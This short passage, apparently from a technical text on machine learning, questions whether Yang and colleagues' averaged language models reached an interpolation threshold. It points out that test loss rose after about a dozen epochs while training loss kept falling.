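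Yang and colleagues averaged the language models and found the behaviour that the theory predicts, but this doesn't show that the models were at an interpolation threshold. The models' test loss began to rise after about a dozen epochs, while their training loss was still falling.
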